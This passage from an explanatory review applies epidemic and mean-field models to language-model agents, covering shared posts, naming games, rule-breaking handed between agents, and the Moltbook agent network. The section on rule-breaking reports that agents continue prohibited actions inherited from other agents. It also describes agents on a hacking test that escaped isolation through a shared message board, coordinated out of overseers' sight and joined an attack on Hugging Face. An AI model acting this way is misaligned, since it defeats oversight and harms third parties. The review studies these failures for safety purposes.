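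On the denser random network, three posts had almost the same overall difference between their two responses (0.087 to 0.090, combining all values of m and k), but their errors were 0.037, 0.073 and 0.113. Even a correction based on both the network and the overall strength of a post's degree dependence would therefore have failed.

Errors grow near a tipping point because each extra sharer persuades others. Suppose that one extra link to a sharing agent leads, on average, to g further links of that kind. Those lead to g² more, and so on, so the total effect is

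1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

In the five-contact example, this amplification is about 2 with 5% seeds, 4.3 with 8% and 12 with 9%. At the tipping point, g reaches 1 and the sum becomes infinite. The first approximation then breaks down, and it is more useful to measure how far the tipping point moves. On the denser random network, the degree average put the tipping point 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points of seeds too low. If the share of seeds falls in that gap, the degree average predicts a cascade through most of the network, but the post reaches only a minority.

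The error therefore came mainly from averaging the responses of agents in different situations before applying the mean-field theory. The theory itself averages over which particular contacts share, and that added little error. The rate equation for the naming game avoided the earlier averaging by keeping every possible memory. El and colleagues, whose model also used each agent's local surroundings, found similar results when agents updated their opinions at different times instead of all at once.

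### Memory, other models and unknown networks

The agents in the study respond only to the post, m and k, and Baumann and Starnini measured their response to exactly those variables. They acknowledge that theory and simulation should therefore agree. The failure of the degree average is more informative, because it shows that leaving out just one of these variables spoils the prediction.

However, the police post, and to a lesser extent the post about limiting migration, spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than the measured responses predicted. On both random networks, the results for the police post were closer to the degree-averaged prediction than to the degree-resolved one. One possible cause is sampling error. Each probability was measured with 200 queries, so its standard error is up to 0.035. Every prediction for a post reuses the same measurements, and small errors have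 larger effects near a tipping point.

Memory is a more serious complication. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) had agents play the naming game, again with a memory of five games, on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed on a word when any agent could meet any other, but they reached agreement in every run when each had four fixed neighbours.

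To find out why, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every game, so that each agent still had four neighbours but the neighbours kept changing. None of these runs reached agreement. The agents had the same number of neighbours and the same responses in both versions, so a theory based only on those two things would predict the same outcome for both. The difference comes from the correlation that builds up between the memories of fixed neighbours, which the mean-field approximation leaves out. Measuring each agent's response more carefully would therefore not have been enough to predict the outcome.

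Such cases were uncommon. In 42 other combinations of model and word pair, every run reached agreement on every network, and in 40 of them the same word won most runs on each network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With "she" and "he", for example, "she" won every run in large well-mixed populations, while "he" won every run among 100,000 agents with four fixed neighbours each.

Passaro and colleagues also found that the position of a few agents can matter more than their number. On a hub-dominated network of 10,000 agents, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn an established word was 3% when they were the hubs, 16% when they were in random positions and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest contacts. Knowing only that 10% of a population is committed to some behaviour is therefore little help in predicting what will happen next. Baumann and Starnini chose their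 seeds at random, so their tipping points don't apply to a post that starts with the hubs, although they expect their theory can be extended to that case.

Their results also come from one language model and one prompt. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives a reason to expect other models to behave differently. Itkin, an independent researcher, measured how strongly agents follow a majority as the group grows. GPT-4o followed a weak majority less in larger groups, but DeepSeek's chat model showed no such decline. The decline disappeared when the prompt told GPT-4o how many agents held each opinion instead of leaving it to count them in a list. Mistral 7B's response still depended on the number of contacts even though every prompt gave it the exact numbers, so miscounting a long list can't explain that dependence. Larger models may depend less on degree, in which case the degree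 average would cause less error.

Itkin also tested when a simple averaged model can replace each agent. If all agents respond to the same global signal, such as an inflation rate or a list of trending posts, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the population size. If they respond only to their neighbours, the error depends on how many contacts different agents have and does not disappear in a larger population. Itkin recorded these predictions in advance, and they held on contact networks that had not been used to develop them. Adding more agents is therefore unlikely to make the degree average accurate.

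For deployed agents, the network may be the biggest obstacle. Its links are rarely known in full, and they change as accounts join, leave and follow one another. A measurement made for one network works on another only if it covers the degrees that occur there. The number of queries grows with the square of the largest degree, so hubs with ten times as many contacts would require about 200 million queries per post instead of two million. Real social networks also contain many groups whose members follow one another, which makes the assumption that an agent's contacts share independently less accurate. The theory then needs further corrections.

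### Wrong answers grouped by number of contacts

In *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) had already grouped language-model agents by degree, the number of contacts an agent listens to, to study how wrong answers spread. For each degree, a mean-field equation tracks the fractions of agents that are truthful, hallucinating or unaware of the answer. An agent's chance of changing state depends on how many of its contacts are truthful and how many are hallucinating. This is a degree-resolved response, but unlike the sharing of a post, the changes are reversible.

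Jain and colleagues prove that a network in which every agent is truthful returns to that state after a small disturbance. The proof assumes that an agent surrounded by truthful contacts never gives up a correct answer. This assumption is demanding, because a model that sometimes makes mistakes even when all its contacts are truthful would keep introducing new errors. The theorem also doesn't establish how large a disturbance the network can recover from.

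A later paper, *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025), tested a similar equation on 100 agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The paper fitted the equation to the first 150 interactions and used it to predict how the fraction of truthful agents would change afterwards. The correlation between the predicted and observed curves averaged 0.93 over ten runs, which shows that they rose and fell together but not that grouping agents by degree was necessary. The method also requires running the population for a while before predicting the rest, whereas Baumann and Starnini measured agents one at a time.

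The later paper also found that more agents ended up truthful when the best-connected ones received the correct documents. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that correct and incorrect information both spread more effectively from central agents. Two networks could therefore start with the same fraction of wrong answers and end up with very different fractions.

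In a recent tutorial from the same line of research, *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026) track only the fractions of correct, uncertain and wrong answers in the whole population, without separate equations for each degree. They prove that these fractions settle at a single equilibrium under certain conditions, and note that applying the result to a real network depends on how accurate the mean-field approximation is. The study of posts suggests that the approximation would be least accurate where agents' numbers of contacts vary widely and affect how they respond.

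That dependence may be weaker for factual claims. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, introduced a false claim through one of six agents running on Grok 4.3 and varied the number of contacts per agent. With two, four and five contacts, the first agent passed the claim on to an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others, which is a third of the agents exposed in each case. More links spread the claim to more agents but did not change how likely each exposed agent was to adopt it. However, the experiment had only 36 tasks, and the constant third could also mean that nearly all exposed agents adopted about a third of the claims and almost none adopted the rest.

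## Errors and rule-breaking passed between AI agents

In their experiment with Grok agents, Niu and colleagues counted how many other agents the first agent passed a false claim to. Epidemiologists call the average of such counts the reproduction number, R. If R is 2, one case leads on average to two more, then four, then eight. If R is below 1, the chain eventually stops. Because R is an average, two populations with the same R can have very different chances of an outbreak.

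### The chance that a chain dies out

The standard model of early spread is a branching process. It starts with one case, and each case passes the state on to a random number of new ones, independently of the others. The model assumes that there is always an uninfected agent to reach, which is reasonable only while cases are rare. It also assumes that one contact can be enough to pass the state on, whereas the agents in Baumann and Starnini's study of shared posts often waited until several contacts had shared a post before sharing it themselves.

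Let x be the probability that a chain started by one case dies out. If the first case infects n others, the whole chain dies out only if all n of their chains do, which has probability xⁿ. Averaging over n gives

x = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + …,

where pₙ is the probability that a case infects n others.

If all cases are equally infectious and their numbers differ only by chance, those numbers follow a Poisson distribution, and the equation becomes

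x = e^(−R(1 − x)).

For R = 3 the solution is about 0.06. (x = 1 also solves the equation, but when R is above 1 the smaller solution is the correct one.)

Real cases are often far from equally infectious. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), Lloyd-Smith and colleagues point to the SARS epidemic, in which certain people infected unusually large numbers of others. Epidemiologists call these superspreading events. The dispersion parameter k measures how unevenly cases share the transmission. The number of people a case infects then has a variance of R + R²/k, so a small k means that most cases infect nobody and a few infect many. The equation for dying out becomes

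x = [1 + R(1 − x)/k]^(−k).

If R stays at 3 and k is 0.16, the value Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated for SARS in Singapore, the solution is about 0.76.

| With R = 3 | Differences only by chance | k = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a case infects nobody | 5% | 62% |
| Chance that a chain dies out | 6% | 76% |
| Average number of cases in the fifth generation | 243 | 243 |
| The same average, counting only chains that last that long | 258 | 1,009 |

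An equation for the average number of cases contains only R, so it predicts the same growth in both columns. In the uneven population, about three quarters of the chains die out, and the rest are about four times as large as those in the even population. A short record can therefore be misleading. With k = 0.16, five separate introductions all die out 26% of the time, and an observer might then conclude that the disease cannot spread. If cases differed only by chance, the probability that all five would die out would be less than one in a million.

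*Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* reports that early modelling studies gave the virus behind COVID-19 a dispersion parameter (k) similar to that of SARS. But k is easy to overestimate, because the cases that infect nobody are the easiest to miss. According to *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, leaving these cases out makes the estimate of k about ten times larger. An AI developer that investigated only the incidents that had spread would overestimate k for the same reason.

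Transmission between AI agents can be uneven too. In simulated groups of 30 agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that 53% of the agents affected by harmful content in shared files passed it to no one, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions.

### Starting, continuing and stopping

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab apply the epidemic model to rule-breaking. An agent occasionally starts to break a rule during ordinary work, which they call accidental mutation. Other agents that receive its unfinished work or messages may continue the violation, which is contagion. Recovery happens when an affected agent corrects itself, though the recovery rate in the equations also covers agents that someone else isolates or resets. The model's weights stay the same throughout because the harmful plan exists only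 in the agent's context.

Even a very rare first occurrence becomes likely in a large population. If an agent starts a violation with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one in M independent decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 decisions and 63% for 10,000.

What happens next depends on R. If all agents are alike,

R = h × T × a,

where h is the number of handoffs an affected agent makes per hour, T is the average number of hours before something stops it, and a is the probability that a recipient continues the violation. The rate of first occurrences, p, does not appear. Halving p halves the number of chains that start, but each chain is as likely to spread as before.

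If the agents differ, averaging their individual values of R can give the wrong answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents would each pass a violation to 0.2 others, while the remaining 100 deal only with one another and would each pass it to 1.5. The average is 0.33, which suggests that every chain will die out, yet a violation that starts among the 100 can spread through most of them. The same error arose in the example of the hundred patches, where the average growth rate was negative but the population grew in one patch. Wu and colleagues avoid it by making a table of how many agents of each type are reached by an affected agent of a given type. They then calculate R as the table's long-run growth factor, which is 1.5 in this example.

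### Agents that continue what they would not start

To measure how readily agents continue a violation, Wu and colleagues built 20 simulated workplace scenarios, covering matters such as customer refunds, software releases and medical data. In each one, the agent could inspect the situation, take a prohibited action or complete the task safely. It faced the scenario under three conditions:

- a legitimate task
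- a direct request for the prohibited action
- an unfinished job from another agent, which had inspected the situation and was about to take the prohibited action, with an instruction to continue.

A model with weakened safeguards wrote the unfinished jobs in advance. A protected log recorded prohibited actions, and only those the new agent carried out itself counted as harm. The table gives the share of scenarios with such harm.

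| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Inherited job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 never took the prohibited action during legitimate work and usually did not take it when asked directly, but it took it in more than half of the inherited jobs. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests would therefore have underestimated how often it continues a violation. Two other models showed the same pattern, though they received the inherited job in a slightly different format.

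Each model faced each scenario only once per condition, so the smaller differences are uncertain. For Qwen, two scenarios led to harm only when the model inherited the job, and one only when it was asked directly, a difference that could easily be chance. For DeepSeek, nine scenarios led to harm only when the model inherited the job, and none only when it was asked directly.

The zeros for legitimate tasks are also weak evidence. A model with no violations in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 13.9%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a violation. So the experiment supports a large gap between the rates of starting and continuing violations, but it does not show how rarely models start them.

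It also doesn't measure recovery. An agent that took no prohibited action may have refused, completed the task safely or run out of time. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues cut the inherited jobs short. DeepSeek then caused no harm in 60 runs, but it completed none safely. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved.

Nobody can calculate R from these results without the handoff and recovery rates, but the results do show that a few handoffs might be enough to push R above 1. If recipients continue a violation 55% of the time, R passes 1 once an affected agent makes about 1.8 handoffs before it stops. At 40%, it takes 2.5 handoffs. These figures assume that real handoffs have the same effect as the constructed ones. Wu and colleagues did not test this, or whether an affected agent would pass the violation on to a third.

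### What a test of isolated agents omits

Suppose a developer tests three systems by running each agent alone, and finds that agents in all three start a violation once in 10,000 decisions. In use, each system has 1,000 agents, and an affected agent makes two handoffs per hour. The systems differ only in how often recipients continue a violation and how soon affected agents stop.

| System | Incident rate in isolation | Chance that a recipient continues | Average time until it stops | R | Average number affected per first occurrence |
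|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 2 hours | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 2 hours | 2 | about 400 |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 20 minutes | 0.33 | 1.5 |

When R is below 1, the average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. In system B, some affected agents stop almost at once and others continue for many hours. If the chance of stopping is the same at every moment, the number of recipients has a dispersion parameter of 1, and the probability that a chain dies out is 1/R when R is above 1. Half of the chains in system B affect only a few agents and the other half reach about 800 of the 1,000, assuming that no agent is affected twice, so few chains are close to the average size of 400.

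The isolated test gives the same result for all three systems because an isolated agent can't receive a violation from another agent or pass one on. To tell the systems apart, the developer would have to give agents another agent's unfinished violation, as Wu and colleagues did. The developer would also have to record which agents read which messages and how long affected agents keep breaking the rules.

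Running agents separately does not guarantee isolation. Wu and colleagues examined 14 ways of deploying agents for evaluations, using public code. In the default set-up of one coding tool, a program in one container could read new data from another container once it had the address. The same attempt failed in a different framework, which gave each run its own network. No language model took part in these checks, so they show that a path exists but not that agents would find it.

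### The message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines transcripts from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but one set up a message board on shared infrastructure. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 within five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

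If at least 20,000 agents were running, no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. The 3.5% figure would be a poor predictor of what an agent does after finding the board. Agents that found it had usually been looking for a way to cheat already, so the 90% figure would not be a good estimate for agents in general.

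The incident fits the idea that agents continue what others have started, but it does not clearly show contagion. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they shared a reason to cheat and could have done so at the same time even without messaging each other. Wijk and colleagues did find that agents achieved things together that they probably could not have achieved alone, so communication affected what the group could do.

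A simple branching process would also describe the board poorly, because one message can reach hundreds of agents at once. Influence was very uneven. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received assignments that could be traced to it.

### False statements that agents reuse

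Ordinary mistakes can spread in the same way when agents build on one another's work. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a single false statement through a team of agents. Agents count as having adopted the statement if they repeat it as true or rely on it, but not if they mention it to reject it.

Their model gives each agent i a probability sᵢ of having adopted the statement, and updates it after every round:

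sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

The first term covers agents that had already adopted the statement and did not drop it, where δ is the probability of dropping it. The second covers new adoptions. Each agent j whose output agent i reads has one chance per round to pass the statement on, and succeeds with probability β if it has adopted the statement. The product Π is the probability that all of these agents fail.

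The mean-field step multiplies these probabilities as if the agents that i reads were independent. Suppose i reads two agents, each with a 50% chance of having adopted the statement, and β is 0.37. The equation gives i a 34% chance of adopting it in the next round. But if both agents copy everything from the same source, either both have adopted the statement or neither has, and the chance is 30%. The equation modestly overestimates the spread here because two copies of one source provide less exposure than two independent sources.

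The equation is also deterministic. An average adoption of 50% could mean that half the agents adopt the statement in every run, or that all of them adopt it in half the runs and none do in the rest. The equation gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot give the chance that an error dies out.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to experiments with five agents and five rounds, repeated 20 times for each of four network shapes. They used a random codeword instead of a false statement and counted the agents that repeated it. The fitted curves were typically within about 3 to 7 percentage points of the average share of affected agents. This was a fairly easy test because two adjustable parameters had to fit only four points on each curve. The calculation also gave every agent the same starting probability, so it did not test whether the equation predicts which agents adopt the codeword.

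### A warning sign that can fail

From the equation, Xie and colleagues derive a condition for an error to grow while it is still rare:

β × ρ(A) > δ.

Here ρ(A) measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. It is 4 if five agents all read one another, and 2 if four agents exchange messages only with a central agent. With the values fitted to the fully connected team, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the left side is 1.48 and the condition correctly predicts rapid growth.

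The condition fails for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. No agent's output comes back to it, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth for any value of β. Yet in the five-agent chain experiment, 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword, since an error can travel the length of a short chain without feedback.

Conversely, the condition can predict growth when a false claim reaches few agents. Xie and colleagues built a layer that checks claims before other agents receive them. In one team, it reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that adopted a false claim fell from 80% to 18%. The condition still predicted growth because the fitted δ was zero, but the growth was too slow to reach many agents before the work ended. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

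### Where the error starts

Xie and colleagues also tested six widely used frameworks for building teams of agents, using teams of three or four. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run, even though the teams included an agent to review the work. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents adopted it, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points between runs.

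These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread. An agent has good reason to trust its own instructions, so it is likely to repeat what they contain more confidently than it would its own guess. A team of three or four also reaches 100% after only two or three more agents adopt the mistake.

The position of the first affected agent made a large difference in two frameworks where a supervisor coordinates the others.

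| Framework | Error starts with the supervisor | Error starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

If the error were equally likely to start with any of the four agents in LangGraph, the average share affected would be about 32%, which is not close to either outcome. Testing each position separately would reveal the difference, as it did when Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents at the hubs of a much larger network.

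Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as agents build more work on them, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work containing the error. These averages would rise with any delay, and they don't measure how hard the later corrections were.

### Enough links to be reliable, too few to spread errors

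Removing links between agents may limit the spread of errors, but it also leaves agents fewer ways to check one another's answers. Niu and colleagues ask when a team can have enough links for reliable answers without letting errors multiply. They keep the number of agents fixed and vary only the number of links.

The reliability calculation assumes that each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If every answer is independently correct with probability 0.65, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right at least 90% of the time.

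For contagion, they use

R = a × τ × d,

where d is the number of links per agent, a is the probability that an agent exposed to an error adopts and repeats it, and τ is the average number of exposures over each link before the sender corrects itself. With 32 agents and τ at 0.12, the acceptable range depends on a.

| Chance of adopting an error | R with 16 links | Numbers of links that meet both requirements |
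|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1 in 3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 1.28 | None |

The calculation relies on the agents' answers being independent. If all the agents ran on one model and always made the same mistakes, a vote among them would be right 65% of the time however many neighbours each agent had.

The upper limit depends on how agents communicate. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, an extra link weakens the existing ones, and R stays the same. Niu and colleagues conclude that judging a network's risk requires knowing how much passes along each link as well as which agents are linked.

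They checked the contagion half of the argument with 21,000 simulated runs of 32 simple agents that used no language model. A run counted as an outbreak if the error reached at least seven agents. When exposed agents adopted an error one time in three, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at R = 0.64 and in 19.6% at R = 1.20. The risk rose gradually with R, whereas the averaged equations switch from decline to growth at exactly R = 1.

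Even at R = 2.4, only 58% of runs became outbreaks. The simulated agents corrected themselves at random times, which gives a dispersion parameter of about 1, as in system B. A branching process with that dispersion predicts that a chain survives with probability 1 − 1/R, which is also 58%. The close match is partly luck, because the formula assumes an unlimited population. A branching process with the same R in which cases differ only by chance would predict 88%, so R alone would have given a poor forecast.

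The constant one-third adoption rate in the experiment with six Grok agents came from the design. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and a score of 0.80 for the claim it received. In all 420 decisions, the model sided with the higher score or, if the two were equal, answered that it was unsure. Two of the six agents had scores below 0.80, so those two adopted the claim whenever they received it and the others never did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a language model would accept another's mistake without such scores.

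The results from Niu and colleagues show that R can be a poor guide to how far a claim will spread in a small team. When all six agents were linked, the first one passed the claim to 1.67 others on average, which would suggest an outbreak in a large population. But every chain that the researchers followed to the end in that network stopped after one step, because the first agent had already reached every agent that would accept the claim.

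## Moltbook, a social network of AI agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agents, their contacts and usually their messages, but nobody did this on Moltbook, a public website that opened in January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to take part. They post, comment, vote and join topic communities called submolts, while humans watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf.

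For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments made by 185,000 active agents in Moltbook's first eight months. That is about 4.7 comments per post and 106 per agent.

### What the average post conceals

Only 0.49% of the posts have 100 comments or more, but these posts hold about 62% of all comments.

| Posts | Average number of comments, approximate |
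|---|---|
| All posts | 4.7 |
| Posts with at least 100 comments | 590 |
| All other posts | 1.8 |
| All posts except spam-flooded threads | 2.3 |

The typical post has no comments, so none of these averages describes it. Outside the spam-flooded threads, only 1.83 million of 4.16 million posts received a comment.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia describe the largest threads with a power law, in which the share of posts with n comments is proportional to n^(−α). They estimate α at 2.22 for posts with at least 100 comments. The share with more than n comments then falls as n^(−1.22), so threads with over 1,000 comments are about 17 times rarer than threads with over 100. With this exponent, the largest 1% of threads among those with at least 100 comments would hold about 44% of that group's comments.

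The exponent also determines whether an average is informative. If α is 2 or less, a pure power law has an infinite mean, so the sample average tends to keep rising as the sample grows and includes larger cases. Posts per submolt have an exponent of 1.54, so their average mainly reflects the size of the largest submolts. The exponent is 2.40 for subscribers per submolt and also above 2 for comments, so these averages settle, but slowly. The figures for posts and subscribers exclude the five communities that every new agent joins by default.

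A pure power law fits the comments well only during the launch phase, with an exponent of about 2.0. Over all eight months, a lognormal distribution fits better, meaning that the logarithm of thread size follows a bell curve and very large threads are rarer than under a power law. A power law with an exponential cutoff at large sizes fits about as well as the lognormal.

One possible reason is the way threads grow. A lognormal distribution arises when a quantity is the product of many independent random factors. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia find that a thread's percentage growth per half hour falls rapidly with age, and is about 17 times smaller at ten hours than at one hour. If chance makes some threads grow a little faster than others in each interval, their sizes should become roughly lognormal. The number of agents active each week also fell more than tenfold after the launch, which left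 fewer agents to fill a giant thread. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia don't test either explanation, but the change shows that an exponent from the launch weeks doesn't reliably describe later months.

An average over posts can also misstate what agents read. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of nine days of activity, found that adversarial posts, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, received six times as much engagement as normal ones. If 1% of posts were adversarial, they would receive about 5.7% of the engagement. The average over posts leaves out the covariance between how harmful a post is and how much attention it gets.

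### Large threads without influence

In the example of the hundred patches, the crowded patch drove the population's growth because individuals multiplied there, but a crowded thread can form without its commenters influencing one another. If a thousand agents each see the same post at the top of a page and comment without reading the other comments, the thread may look like superspreading even though nothing spreads from one commenter to the next.

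De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) showed in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that copying can produce heavy tails too. They used simple models of a wiki whose records include what each agent could see before writing. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the distribution whether agents influence one another.

Some of the concentration on Moltbook had a simpler cause, which was four accounts posting within fractions of a second of one another. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) traced 32% of all comments to these accounts. Their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

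Shared instructions explain more of it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studied 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days. Every agent that installs Moltbook downloads a file from the site at regular intervals and follows it as a checklist. One submolt, "general", held 63% of all posts and was the only community named in the posting examples in the site's instructions. Most of the content in "general" was automated messages for creating crypto tokens.

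Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare behaviour before and after each change. In early February, the instruction on how often to check the site changed from every few hours to every 30 minutes. Posts multiplied faster than comments, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Thousands of agents changed their behaviour together because they had received the same instruction, and an observer could easily mistake this for agents influencing one another.

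These comparisons have no control group, and activity was changing for other reasons too. The data cover only four days after the archive first captured the March version. Even so, the changes were large and mostly in the direction one would expect from the new instructions.

### Replies that go no further

If agents influenced one another through conversation, comments should lead to more comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz 2026) found very little of this in the first three and a half days. The average post received 7.7 direct replies, but the average comment received only 0.07, and 93.5% of comments received none. Almost all comments were therefore direct replies to a post. If each reply counts as a transmission, the reproduction number R among comments is 0.07, and a chain that starts with one comment has about 1.08 comments on average.

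Holtz also found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. One of the most frequent templates, a memecoin advertisement, appeared 2,050 times. Hardly any two of the other messages shared most of their words. Agents that picked up ideas from one another would probably reword them at least sometimes, so this pattern looks more like scripts posting fixed text.

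Later threads were somewhat deeper. In discussions with 25 to 99 comments, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the longest chain of replies typically had three comments and rarely more than seven. According to the fitted trends, a thread with four times as many comments is about 4.6 times as wide but only 15% deeper. In a branching process with R equal to 1, width and depth would both double.

An agent can read a comment and change its behaviour without replying, so *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared what agents wrote before and after an interaction. To measure how similar two posts were, the study converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

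In one test, Li, Li and Zhou examined whether agents learned from votes. They divided each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts and identified the 30% of the posts in each block with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. An agent that learned from votes would write its next block more like the popular posts and less like the unpopular ones. On average, agents did not do this, and the results were almost the same when the scores were shuffled at random.

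They also checked whether agents wrote more like a post after commenting on it. The average change was again close to zero, and about the same as for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. No fixed group of agents stayed influential, since the most prominent agents changed from day to day.

After the first few days, the average meaning of the site's posts nevertheless barely changed from one day to the next, although individual posts remained very different from one another. Someone who tracked only the daily average might conclude that the agents had reached a consensus.

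These tests are good evidence against strong influence on what agents write about, but they only work for agents with long posting histories, which excludes most accounts. Scripts that post fixed text can't learn, so including them would hide learning among other agents. The tests also don't measure whether votes or comments make an agent post more often.

### Evidence that agents do respond

By contrast, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, argue from data on 148,000 agents in the first month that agents respond strongly to rewards. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. Among agents with more than a handful of karma points, the site's measure of popularity, this share fell from about 60% for the most popular agents to about 35% for the least popular.

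Chance could explain much of this. If an agent has n posts and the most popular one is equally likely to be any of them, the expected share of its posts that come after the most popular one is (n − 1)/(2n). This is 33% for an agent with three posts and close to 50% for an agent with many. Agents that post only three or four times and ignore votes would therefore have a share of about 35% on average. The 60% is harder to explain by chance, but agents' most popular posts may have come early because early posts got more attention. Comparing these agents with similar ones that received fewer votes would help to separate these explanations.

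Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their own profile after their most popular post than before it. But agents that were active for at least a week drifted away from their profiles anyway, so the votes may not be the cause. The finding is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's, because an agent can move away from its profile without moving towards what earned it votes.

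The evidence on local norms is more direct. Feng and colleagues identified recurring styles of post in 130 of 189 submolts, though shared templates could also produce these. They then examined reactions to the flood of token-creation messages, which made up 57% of all posts that month and 96% on 9 February. Among 886 posts that discussed the flood in submolts unrelated to crypto, 305 complained about it. Some agents, or their owners, were therefore reacting to what others posted, but these complaints made up only about 0.03% of the month's posts.

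Hostility also clustered within threads. Conflict appeared in 13.7% of comments under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. The hostility may have spread from the post to the comments, or a divisive topic may have provoked both.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for phrases spreading among agents. In their main model, an agent's chance of adopting a phrase rises from under 1% with no exposure to about 9% after ten exposures, and later levels off. But in a second model, of the time until adoption, each further exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh also count any shared sequence of two to five words as a cascade, so agents that use the same template appear to influence one another.

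De Marzo, Marin and Garcia suggest that the heavy tails make Moltbook vulnerable to misinformation, which could persist indefinitely however weakly it spreads. They rely on a theorem about epidemics in networks with very large hubs. But they fitted distributions of comments, posts and subscribers, which don't measure how many agents would pass a claim on. Comments in the early threads drew an average of only 0.07 replies each, far too few to sustain an epidemic, although a claim could still reach many agents directly from one popular post.

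### Who and what the counts include

Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, about eight times the number that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found to be active. Dividing the comments by registered agents instead of active ones gives 13 per agent instead of 106. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the registrations, an average of 88 agents per person according to Roytburg (2026) in Fortune. According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, one security researcher said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent. If one person's agents share the same instructions, sampling 88 of them may provide little more information than sampling one.

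Humans could also write the posts themselves. To estimate how often they did, Ning Li measured how regularly each account posted, assuming that an agent on a schedule posts at even intervals. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular and 54.8% were highly irregular. After a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents, 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, which suggests that these accounts had attentive owners.

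But irregular timing does not prove that a human was writing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active near the end of their study. The busiest account's typical gap between actions was 0.012 seconds, far too short for a person. The 54.8% therefore probably includes many scripts that post in bursts.

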